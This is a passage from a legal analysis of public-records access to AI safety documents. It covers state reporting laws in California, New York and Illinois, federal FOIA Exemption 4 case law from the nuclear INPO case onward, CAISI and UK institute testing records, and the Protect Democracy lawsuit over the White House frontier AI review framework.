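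The act lets officials ask for access to the report "with redactions", and a dispute could arise if a company gives them a copy with fewer passages removed than the one on its website. The exemption doesn't literally cover that copy, because it isn't unredacted, so the office would have to justify withholding the extra passages under Illinois's general exemptions. The office would no doubt argue that the exemption still applies, because legislators can't have meant to protect the complete report but expose a nearly complete one. A company can avoid the problem by giving officials the public version, or by letting them read the fuller one without keeping a copy.

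Even with redactions, the audits may reveal things that the internal-use summaries won't. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to continuously monitor the models it uses internally, and the monitoring fails for nine days in 2028. An auditor who considered this a material deviation would have to describe it. Larkfield could probably redact how the monitor works, but it would have a harder time redacting the failure itself. The public might learn about the failure from Larkfield's own website, while every state office could still refuse to release the summary that mentions it.

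### The three states compared

| State and record | Recipient | Exempt? | What the public gets instead, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California:** incident report | Cal OES | Yes | Anonymized annual report, from January 1, 2027 |
| **California:** internal-use risk summary | Cal OES | Yes | Nothing required |
| **California:** covered employee report | Attorney General | Yes | Anonymized annual report, from January 1, 2027 |
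| **New York:** incident report | DFS office | Yes | Anonymized annual report, from January 1, 2028 |
| **New York:** internal-use risk summary | DFS office | Yes, despite the wrong section number | Nothing required, but the annual report may discuss the subject |
| **New York:** ownership statement | DFS office | No, but the company can claim competitive injury | List of companies that have filed; no publication date set |
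| **Illinois:** incident report | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Yes | Anonymized annual report, by January 1, 2029 |
| **Illinois:** internal-use risk summary | Emergency management agency | Yes | Nothing required, but the annual report may discuss the subject |
| **Illinois:** covered employee report | Emergency management agency or Attorney General | Probably, despite the wrong section number | Nothing required |
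| **Illinois:** redacted audit report | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No | Same report and a summary on the company's website within 30 days of receipt; audits start in 2028 |
| **Illinois:** unredacted audit report and working papers | Normally neither office | Yes, if either office has them | Redacted report only |
| **Illinois:** ownership statement | Emergency management agency | No, but general exemptions may apply | List of companies that have filed; statements due from January 1, 2027 |

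## Nuclear safety reports and voluntary AI testing

FOIA has no exemption written for AI safety documents, so a federal agency that wants to withhold a developer's risk assessment has to use one of nine general exemptions. The most likely is Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets as well as "privileged or confidential" business or financial information obtained from outside the government. Judges have disagreed for half a century about what "confidential" means in this exemption. The case that most resembles today's AI testing concerned nuclear power plants.

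### The nuclear industry's private reports

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety. Its analysts asked plant employees for candid accounts of what had gone wrong, then sent reports to the industry. INPO also gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC didn't share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a citizens' group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, and the group sued.

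At the time, courts used a test from a 1974 case about national park concessions. Information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information in the future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. The trial judge thought the NRC would get worse information if it broke its promise to INPO.

In 1987 an appeals panel pointed out that the NRC could order plant operators to hand over the reports, and sent the case back for evidence on whether reports obtained that way would be less useful. In 1991 another appeals panel asked for testimony from working-level employees about how much confidentiality mattered to them.

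That testimony never came, because the full court took over the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), seven of the eleven judges ruled for the NRC. They kept the 1974 test for information that companies must give the government. For commercial information that a company gives voluntarily, they adopted an easier test, under which the information is confidential if the company wouldn't customarily release it to the public. They reasoned that the government will get required information anyway and mainly needs it to be reliable, but may stop getting volunteered information if officials disclose it.

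The majority called this "a matter of common sense". That is probably true for a control-room operator deciding whether to admit a mistake, but less obviously true for the companies, which the NRC licenses and could have compelled to provide the reports. The group also alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered its own system. The majority answered that FOIA doesn't require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. A regulator can therefore make safety reports harder for the public to obtain by asking for them instead of requiring them.

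Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented. She argued that the reports would show how well the NRC did its job, which is what FOIA is for, and that the new test meant "virtual abandonment of federal court scrutiny". She cited a case in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried to withhold a manufacturer's animal tests on silicone breast implants. The tests reflected badly on the product, so the company would not customarily have published them. Under the majority's test, a company's custom of keeping unfavorable information private becomes a legal reason to withhold it.

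The arrangement with INPO also reduced what the NRC published. *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 GAO report for Congress, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in notices that were not public.

### What "confidential" means now

The Supreme Court discarded the 1974 test in a case about food stamps. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received through the program. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but not the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found that releasing the amounts might cause some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them. A grocers' trade association appealed after the department chose not to.

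The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that companies don't have to show substantial competitive harm to keep records confidential under FOIA, because "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed the law. New York's records law still requires that kind of proof. If no specific exemption covers a record, a company may now find it easier to keep the record secret at a federal agency than at a New York one.

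The justices held that commercial information is confidential "at least" where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The stores met both conditions, so the court didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary.

The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider both conditions, and adds that an agency can imply an assurance of confidentiality, for example by protecting similar records for years. Under the department's *Step-by-Step Guide*, information that a company keeps private stays confidential even if the agency promised nothing. It normally loses that status only if the agency indicated, when it received the information, that it would publish it. An agency that wants to publish safety findings should therefore say so before it receives them.

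For voluntary submissions, trial judges in Washington still follow the nuclear case and don't require the government to have promised secrecy. A recent example is *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided on August 24, 2026. Tyson Foods had given the government its method for calculating the emissions of a "climate-friendly" beef brand, and an environmental group asked for it. The group argued that officials had never assured Tyson of secrecy. The judge replied that neither the Supreme Court nor the D.C. Circuit requires such an assurance, and ruled for the government.

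Requesters can also argue that a record isn't "commercial". In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit affirmed an order to release federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their workers, holding that the reports were not commercial, according to the American Society of Access Professionals' *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026). FOIA lets people sue where they live, so a Californian could rely on that ruling. The ruling would probably not help much with AI risk assessments, which concern a company's main product. In a case about suppliers of execution drugs, the D.C. Circuit (2023) listed INPO's nuclear safety reports and manufacturers' safety data on medical devices among its examples of commercial information.

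### The foreseeable harm rule

Before the food stamp ruling, Congress had limited agencies' power to withhold exempt records. For requests made after June 30, 2016, an agency can withhold such a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The newspaper's request was older, so the justices didn't consider this rule.

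Federal lawyers have argued that Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself. Under that reading, any release of confidential information would count as harm, so requiring agencies to foresee harm before withholding records would have no effect. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected the argument and held that the agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

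The requester, science writer Charles Seife, still lost. He wanted records on a muscular dystrophy drug made by Sarepta, which the FDA had approved even though its reviewers unanimously recommended against it. The agency released more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the reports on two small trials. A Sarepta executive explained how rivals could use the redacted details to design their own studies, and Seife's own expert conceded that some of the information had a "small incremental value to competitors". The judges found this enough to justify the redactions, and added that FOIA has no exception for records that would serve public health.

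The harm must therefore be real, but it can be small. The dissenters in the 2019 food stamp case wanted a similar standard, requiring proof of some harm but not substantial harm. The essay *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* argues that the ruling in that case made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, and that two later appeals court decisions could reduce its effect.

An agency can still fail to prove even a small harm. In *Farm Labor Organizing Committee v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a farmworkers' union wanted to know which companies bought tobacco from growers that the department had investigated. Eight growers objected in unsworn letters, which the judge refused to accept as evidence. Five others swore that they kept their buyers' names private, but said nothing about harm. A department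 official predicted that growers would lose business, but didn't explain how she knew. The judge found this inadequate, but she let the department try again and ordered it to release information about only one sale, which was already public.

The rule also affects redaction. In June 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the court record must show that an agency couldn't separate and release more of a document without causing foreseeable harm, according to the Justice Department's *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025). That case involved internal deliberations, but the duty to release separable information also applies to business records.

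### When the company objects

A 1987 executive order requires federal agencies to notify companies before releasing their business records. In the tobacco case, the department wrote to 76 growers and 20 tobacco companies and told them it would release the information if they didn't respond. Only eight growers and four companies objected.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. They can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and removed from their jobs, so they have a personal reason to take objections to disclosure seriously. Courts generally read the act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency usually can't choose to release a record it has found exempt. A company can also use the act to block release in a reverse-FOIA suit, where *Chrysler v. Brown* requires it to rely on a law other than FOIA.

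Government lawyers can also try to use the act to avoid the 2016 foreseeable harm rule, because they don't have to show harm if the act "prohibits" release. The judges in Seife's case based their decision on harm and did not rule on this argument. If other courts accepted it, the rule would have almost no effect on business records.

In a reverse-FOIA suit, a judge reviews the agency's reasons for releasing the record. The helicopter maker Sikorsky and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney brought such a suit to stop a defense agency from releasing its own findings about quality control at their plants. The D.C. Circuit (2010) sent the decision back because the agency had not properly applied Exemption 4. But the judges didn't accept that the exemption protects a company from embarrassment, because the harm had to come from competitors using the information.

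This limit may no longer apply now that the test has changed. Bad publicity can cost a company sales, which sounds like harm to its "commercial or financial interests", the phrase used in Seife's case. The judge in the Tyson case found that rivals could copy the company's method, so he didn't decide whether damage to its reputation would also count. That question matters a great deal for AI safety records, because a competitor can't do much with the fact that another company's monitoring failed.

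### Federal tests of AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the federal government under voluntary agreements with five developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. These agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and the older agreements were renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, the news site MeriTalk reported.

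CAISI depends on cooperation more than the NRC did, because its agreements with developers are voluntary and it has no licensing power over them. It therefore has a stronger claim that disclosure would end the supply of information. Developers might still cooperate, though, since they get free testing and a good relationship with the government in return. In the Second Circuit, CAISI's own fear of losing cooperation wouldn't satisfy the foreseeable harm rule, because only harm to the company counts. The judge in the Tyson case left open whether an agency's fear of losing cooperation is enough.

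**Documents that developers supply** are the hardest to obtain. A description of a model's safeguards or a company's own test results would meet the standard from the nuclear case if the company customarily kept such information private, and CAISI could probably show that rivals would benefit from the details. The models themselves may also be unobtainable, because CAISI never holds a copy if its staff only send questions to a model on the company's servers.

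**Emails between CAISI and a developer** have less protection than emails within or between agencies, which the exemption for internal deliberation covers. In a 2001 case about water rights in the Klamath River basin, the Supreme Court refused to extend that exemption to outsiders pursuing their own interests. CAISI would have to redact business secrets under Exemption 4 and find another ground for withholding the rest.

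**Results that government staff measured** are the most promising target, because Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", and a federal agency doesn't count as one. In 2010 the Second Circuit ordered the Federal Reserve to give Bloomberg details of its emergency loans to banks. The judges held that the Fed had created this information by making the loans, not obtained it from the borrowers. A journalist could make the same argument about a score that CAISI staff produced with their own test.

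CAISI would reply that the score describes a confidential model and exists only because the developer supplied access. Courts protect the parts of government documents that would reveal what a company submitted. But a score on a dangerous-capability test reveals little about how the developer built the model. It also seems unlikely to be a trade secret. The D.C. Circuit refused to treat the performance of airbags as a trade secret, and the judge in the Tyson case later distinguished that from the company's production process.

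A separate law could defeat this argument. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The statute governing these agreements, 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, lets a laboratory exempt results from FOIA for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. NIST called its 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, but the statute defines cooperative agreements broadly and may still cover them. A journalist should request the agreements first, since their terms may determine who can see the results.

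The exemption for internal deliberation only partly protects staff memos, because it usually doesn't cover facts that CAISI can separate from the advice.

Some results could be dangerous to publish, such as the exact steps by which a model helped a tester design a weapon. If officials have properly classified them, Exemption 1 applies. Otherwise the government has had fewer options since *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy couldn't use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base. Unclassified test results that staff produced themselves might not clearly fit any exemption, which gives officials a reason to classify more of them.

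Developers have also published some findings voluntarily. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after CAISI's tests. A company can't easily claim that the facts in its own blog post are private. The posts don't make the rest of the file public, though, because only the specific information disclosed loses its secrecy.

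In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, the journalist Todd Feathers (2024) asked NIST for the agendas and minutes of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that advised on AI measurement and safety and has since been renamed the NIST AI Consortium. NIST sent an interim batch of documents and later another letter, and the request site MuckRock now lists the request as completed. The minutes of a group with many members are, however, much less sensitive than one company's test results. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal organization, asked NIST for emails between institute staff and consortium members that contained words such as "misinformation". The first lawsuit over federal frontier AI records concerns the White House's AI review framework.

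In the Larkfield example, CAISI has the six-page risk summary and a staff memo about the nine-day gap in monitoring. It could withhold the pages on how the monitor works and where security is weak, but it would have more trouble withholding the existence of the gap. Larkfield kept the gap private and submitted the summary voluntarily, so the information is probably confidential, but CAISI would also need to explain what commercial harm it foresees from disclosure. If the only harm it can name is embarrassment, the journalist has a reasonable case. The memo adds little protection for the gap because the gap is a fact, although CAISI could redact its staff's recommendations.

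### Answers to a subpoena

A developer may be required to give the same document to another federal agency. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

The FTC doesn't need Exemption 4 to withhold the answers. Section 21(f) of the FTC Act exempts from FOIA the material the agency receives through compulsory process in an investigation of possible lawbreaking. It also exempts what companies hand over voluntarily "in place of" such process, so a company keeps this protection if it cooperates before a subpoena arrives. Because this is a statutory exemption, FTC officials don't have to determine whether the company kept a document private, and the foreseeable harm rule doesn't apply. A document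 the FTC compels is therefore harder to get than a copy the company gave CAISI voluntarily, whereas judges in the nuclear case gave volunteered information more protection than required information.

Section 21(f) doesn't cover memos written by FTC staff, except where they reproduce a company's material. FOIA has other exemptions for these memos, including one for law enforcement records whose release could interfere with a pending case. The public is more likely to learn about the companies' conduct from the FTC, if it files a complaint or announces a settlement.

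### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute also tests developers' models by agreement and works with CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so people can request its records under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. There is no well-known ruling on a request for its test records, so any prediction of the likely outcome has to be based on the act and on cases about other subjects.

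The main difference from FOIA is that many UK exemptions include a public interest test. Under section 43, officials can withhold a trade secret, or information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. A journalist could concede that a developer would lose business and still win because the public needs to know about a serious safety failure, an argument Seife couldn't make in New York.

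Section 41 is more helpful to developers. It exempts information that the institute obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. It has no separate public interest test, although a court can consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach would be justified.

Like Exemption 4, section 41 doesn't cover what officials produced themselves. In 2006, the Information Tribunal ordered Derry City Council to release a contract between Ryanair and an airport the council owned. It held that the council had not "obtained" the terms from Ryanair, because both sides had agreed to them. A requester could cite that decision to ask for the institute's agreements with developers, and could use similar reasoning to ask for test scores.

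| Record | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Document that a developer wrote | Exemption 4, if the agency foresees commercial harm | Section 41, or section 43 with a public interest test |
| Result that government staff measured | Exemption 4 is doubtful, but a research agreement may protect it for five years | Section 43, or section 22A for continuing research, both with a public interest test |
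| Security-sensitive result | Exemption 1, if classified | Section 24 with a public interest test, or section 23 without one if it came from or relates to an intelligence agency |
| Officials' advice | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36, with a public interest test |

The intelligence exemption could matter more than it appears to in the table. Section 23 covers information from or about GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre. If the center helped test a model's hacking ability, the department could withhold that part of the record even if it was harmless. Section 22A is narrower, applying only while a research program intended for publication is continuing, and only if early release would damage the program or the people involved.

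A requester in Britain can complain to the Information Commissioner without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer, and the Commissioner can order the department to release a record. An American who loses an appeal within a federal agency usually has to sue to get such an order. If the two institutes tested a model together, a journalist can ask both governments for the results. The UK department might withhold anything that came from CAISI under section 27, which protects information that another country supplied in confidence.

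## The lawsuit over the White House AI review framework

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 26-3064 in the federal district court in Washington, is a FOIA lawsuit over records of how the federal government oversees frontier AI models. The plaintiff, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, wants the rules under which the Trump administration reviews new AI models before their release. In October 2026 the government withheld all 60 pages it had found and gave its reasons for each record.

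### The executive order and GOLD EAGLE

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and deciding which count as "covered frontier models", and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders got it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who would get early access.

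The order calls the benchmarking process classified but doesn't use that word for the framework. It also states that the section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define "covered frontier model."

A separate part of the order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and the government would coordinate to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the announcement didn't identify the participating companies, the terms they had accepted or the program's legal basis.

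Protect Democracy doubts that the framework is truly voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended two of its models worldwide. Before the bureau lifted the controls on June 30, one of the models came back, but only for trusted partners whose names the government kept secret. Officials were therefore deciding who could use a frontier model several weeks before the framework existed.

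### A finished framework that nobody published

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official wouldn't describe the contents, and said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

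Companies reviewed the framework with White House staff the next day, and people briefed on those meetings described it to reporters. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the government's 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't released the text.

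### The requests and the suit

Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the framework's text and GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. It also asked for records identifying each program's legal authority and the companies that were taking part or that officials had invited or considered.

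The group asked the agencies to expedite the requests. ONCD answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP told the group to deliver its request by another route, and the other two agencies didn't reply within the ten days that FOIA allows for deciding whether to expedite a request.

The group sued on September 1, three days before the ordinary deadline for the first substantive answers. It could sue that early because FOIA lets a requester go to court over expedited processing alone. It also moved for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. Protect Democracy's proposed order (2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to hand over the records by September 30, along with a Vaughn index of anything withheld.

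Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the records would lose much of their value if they arrived late, because Congress was about to decide whether to renew a cybersecurity law on which GOLD EAGLE relied, and new models were going through the secret review. The memorandum cited earlier cases in which judges had set deadlines so that records would be available during a census, an impeachment and hearings on warrantless wiretapping. A court-ordered deadline can make an agency answer sooner, but the agency can still claim exemptions.

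### From 132 redacted pages to 60 withheld ones

OSTP responded to the suit by producing 132 pages by September 15, far faster than agencies answer most complex FOIA requests. Nearly all of the text was redacted. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the conversation.

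The same day, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records that disclose GOLD EAGLE's terms and were given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programs. It no longer sought the identity of every company that officials had invited or considered.

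The government answered on October 30 in a letter written for all four defendants. The agencies withheld all 30 records in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarizes the letter and its Vaughn index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described the refusal as coming despite the September agreement. But if that agreement only narrowed the request and set a schedule, the agencies could still claim exemptions.

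| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and privilege) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 communications to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (business information) |

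The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Written terms may not exist, or the agencies may not have looked in the right place. This gap gives Protect Democracy a reason to challenge the search, which it can do separately from challenging the exemptions.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6, and no report of one had appeared by early December. The government would normally next file sworn declarations defending the index and ask for judgment without a trial. The judge can also read the withheld records in private, which is practical with only 60 pages.

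### Classifying a record after someone asks for it

Exemption 1 applies only if officials have properly classified a record under an executive order. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, the general order on classification, requires an authorized official to determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

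The White House official's remark in August suggests that the framework was unclassified then, but the remark doesn't prevent the government from classifying the framework later. Section 1.7(d) of the 2009 order allows officials to classify a record even after a FOIA request arrives, as long as nobody has released it to the public under proper authority. They must consider each document individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part personally or direct the work.

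The date of classification therefore matters. If officials classified the framework when they finished it on July 31, the remark on August 3 was mistaken or was about something else. If they classified it after August 7, they need to show that they followed the special procedure for the framework and for any partner communications they also classified late. A properly marked document identifies who classified it and when it should be declassified, so Protect Democracy should press for those details as well as the date.

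The government's wording is also odd. Its letter says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which matches none of the three levels in the 2009 order: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The phrase is closest to Top Secret, which would be a surprising level for a document that White House staff went through with people from several companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia employees also attended the meetings.

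Some company employees hold security clearances, so the meetings don't prove that the framework was unclassified. But officials aren't supposed to send classified information over ordinary email, so if they used it to send AI labs the partner names, they presumably didn't consider the names classified at the time.

The government has good answers to some of this. Judges give substantial weight to an agency's explanation of a threat to national security, and an anonymous remark to a reporter doesn't count as official disclosure. Showing a record to a limited audience doesn't necessarily make it public either. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold reconnaissance photographs that an American ambassador had shown to members of the UN Security Council.

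Officials can also explain why releasing some of this information might be dangerous. A description of how the government guards an unreleased model could help a foreign intelligence service steal it. The 2009 order lets officials classify a compilation if the items together reveal something they don't reveal separately, so the government could argue that a full list of partners shows which banks or utilities have the strongest defensive tools and which don't.

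These arguments are stronger for withholding security details than for withholding all seven pages of the framework. The public order that set up the program already discloses the 30-day review, the existence of trusted partners and the need for security rules. It is hard to see how disclosing the application process for partners, for example, would harm national security.

Government lawyers may cite Protect Democracy's own complaint, in which the group wrote that it "does not seek classified information". But the group wrote this believing that the framework was unclassified, and it wasn't conceding that a later classification would be proper. If the judge finds that the classification was proper, the group will have little left to argue about the classified passages.

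### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that other statutes keep secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn officials about hacking threats. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), published by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that non-federal organizations share with the government. The protections include an exemption from FOIA.

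The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security vulnerability or a way of getting past a security control. It defines a defensive measure as something applied to an information system, or to the data on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat. Under 6 U.S.C. § 1504(d)(3), officials must withhold such material "without discretion" once a company has shared it under the Act, and the foreseeable harm rule doesn't apply.

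On its face, the Act doesn't apply to the framework, because it protects what companies send to officials, and the framework is a policy that the government wrote and sent to companies. A rule about who may test a model, or for how long, also isn't a warning about a vulnerability.

The government's best answer is that parts of the framework came from companies. Three labs commented on a draft, and one might have proposed a way to store models safely or log access to them. The definition of a defensive measure includes procedures, so a passage containing that proposal might qualify. Officials would have to identify the passage and show that the company shared it under the Act. Even then, they could withhold only that passage on this ground.

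The partner communications fit no better. A hospital's name doesn't describe a threat, and it isn't a measure anyone can apply to a computer. The government could argue that early access to a model is itself a defense, because the partner uses the model to find flaws in its own systems. But the Act protects information that a company shares about defenses, and this reading would extend that protection to the identity of almost anyone who buys a security product.

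GOLD EAGLE has a much stronger connection to the Act. A company that reports an unpatched flaw to the clearinghouse sends the kind of information Congress meant to protect. That reasoning does not extend to the terms on which companies join, which can be written without describing any flaw.

The Act's expiry date affects this case less than one might think from the argument over the injunction. The Act lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026. In August the Senate passed a spending bill that would extend it to December 11. The House's version had no extension, but on September 1 Protect Democracy expected the House to accept the Senate's version that week.

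All 30 records date from before September 30, when the Act was still in force. Its sunset clause, 6 U.S.C. § 1510, preserves the protections for information that the government obtained under the Act before expiration. If a partner's name was exempt under the Act, a lapse wouldn't make it available. A lapse would affect information that companies share afterward, and GOLD EAGLE itself. A senior official said at GOLD EAGLE's launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

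### Final policies and internal deliberation

The government claims the deliberative process, presidential communications and attorney-client privileges under Exemption 5. The deliberative process privilege covers drafts and advice but doesn't normally cover the decision itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 doesn't protect the reasons an agency gives for a decision it has already made. FOIA separately requires agencies to make public the statements of policy they have adopted.

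The framework looks like a finished policy. An official called it complete, and the companies then met to review it. The index describes the May executive order as a draft but, according to Bot Mutiny, does not describe the framework as one.

Government lawyers can reply that the July 31 text might have been a proposal that later changed, since discussions with industry about "next steps" were still going on in August. In a 2021 case about draft opinions on endangered fish, the Supreme Court asked whether the agency treated a document as its settled position. If officials have since reviewed models or picked partners under the July 31 text, that text would be hard to call a proposal. If they replaced it, the agencies should say where the newer version is, because Protect Democracy asked for the framework, not a particular draft.

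The presidential communications privilege gives the government a better argument, because it can cover final documents. It protects communications that the president or close White House advisers wrote, or asked for and received, while working on presidential decisions. But the executive order assigned the framework's design to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, in consultation with White House officials. That makes the framework look more like agency policy than advice to the president.

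A judge in the same court has rejected a broad use of this privilege. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), the government tried to withhold an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that agencies were already carrying out. Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle ordered its release and criticized governing by "secret law". The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the AI framework may now be classified, but the facts are otherwise quite similar.

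Sharing the framework with companies also weakens the government's case for withholding it. Under the Supreme Court's Klamath ruling, Exemption 5 doesn't cover communications with outsiders pursuing their own interests, and AI companies have an interest in how officials will review their products. The government's position would be somewhat stronger if it had shown companies the text without giving them copies.

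**The draft executive order** is a much easier case for the government. It dates from nine days before the president signed the final order and, according to the index, includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. All three privileges could apply. Protect Democracy might argue that the lawyers' reasoning became the basis for the program and therefore lost its protection. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), about a legal opinion on how the FBI obtained phone records, because the FBI hadn't adopted the opinion as its own policy.

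The government offers this draft as its record of legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the search apparently found no later memo explaining why the programs are lawful. The published order cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws", so the public still doesn't know which law the administration is relying on.

### The partners' names as business information

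The government says it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD. Customer lists are a standard example of what Exemption 4 protects. Disclosure could also plausibly cause harm, since a rival lab could use the names to approach another lab's most valuable customers. This argument is probably the government's strongest for withholding the names.

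The Exemption 4 argument has one serious weakness. The exemption covers information that the government obtained from someone else, but officials helped confer "trusted partner" status. The Second Circuit made a similar distinction when it ordered the Federal Reserve to disclose its emergency loans to banks. A judge could decide that a customer's name is the AI lab's information but that the decision to clear the customer is the government's. However, it would be difficult to release the decision without the name, and Protect Democracy wants the name.

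The exemption wouldn't protect a name that a lab or the partner has already made public. It also doesn't obviously cover the rest of each message, such as the conditions attached to early access or an official's reason for approving a partner.

### Withholding every word

The October letter says that the 60 pages contain no segregable information. This is the least convincing claim in it.

The communications with labs must have dates, and most are emails, which normally show the sender. In September OSTP left two officials' names legible in its 132 pages. The index discloses the framework's title, and the framework probably repeats language from the public executive order. An agency could release the title, the headings and the repeated language while withholding the details of how it guards the models.

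The government can answer that FOIA doesn't require it to release meaningless fragments, such as "Dear" and "Sincerely". The presidential communications privilege covers whole documents, including the facts in them, so if it applies, the government doesn't have to release any part of them. It also doesn't have to release any part of a draft order if comparing the draft with the signed version would reveal what officials changed. These answers are reasonable for the draft and perhaps for some short emails.

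The agencies' arguments for withholding are weaker for the framework unless the presidential privilege applies. D.C. Circuit precedent requires the court record to show why an agency couldn't release more, so a general statement about 30 records is unlikely to be enough. Without rejecting any of the exemptions, the judge could order the agencies to review the framework again line by line. Protect Democracy's most likely early victory may be a partly redacted copy of the framework.

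### What a ruling could settle

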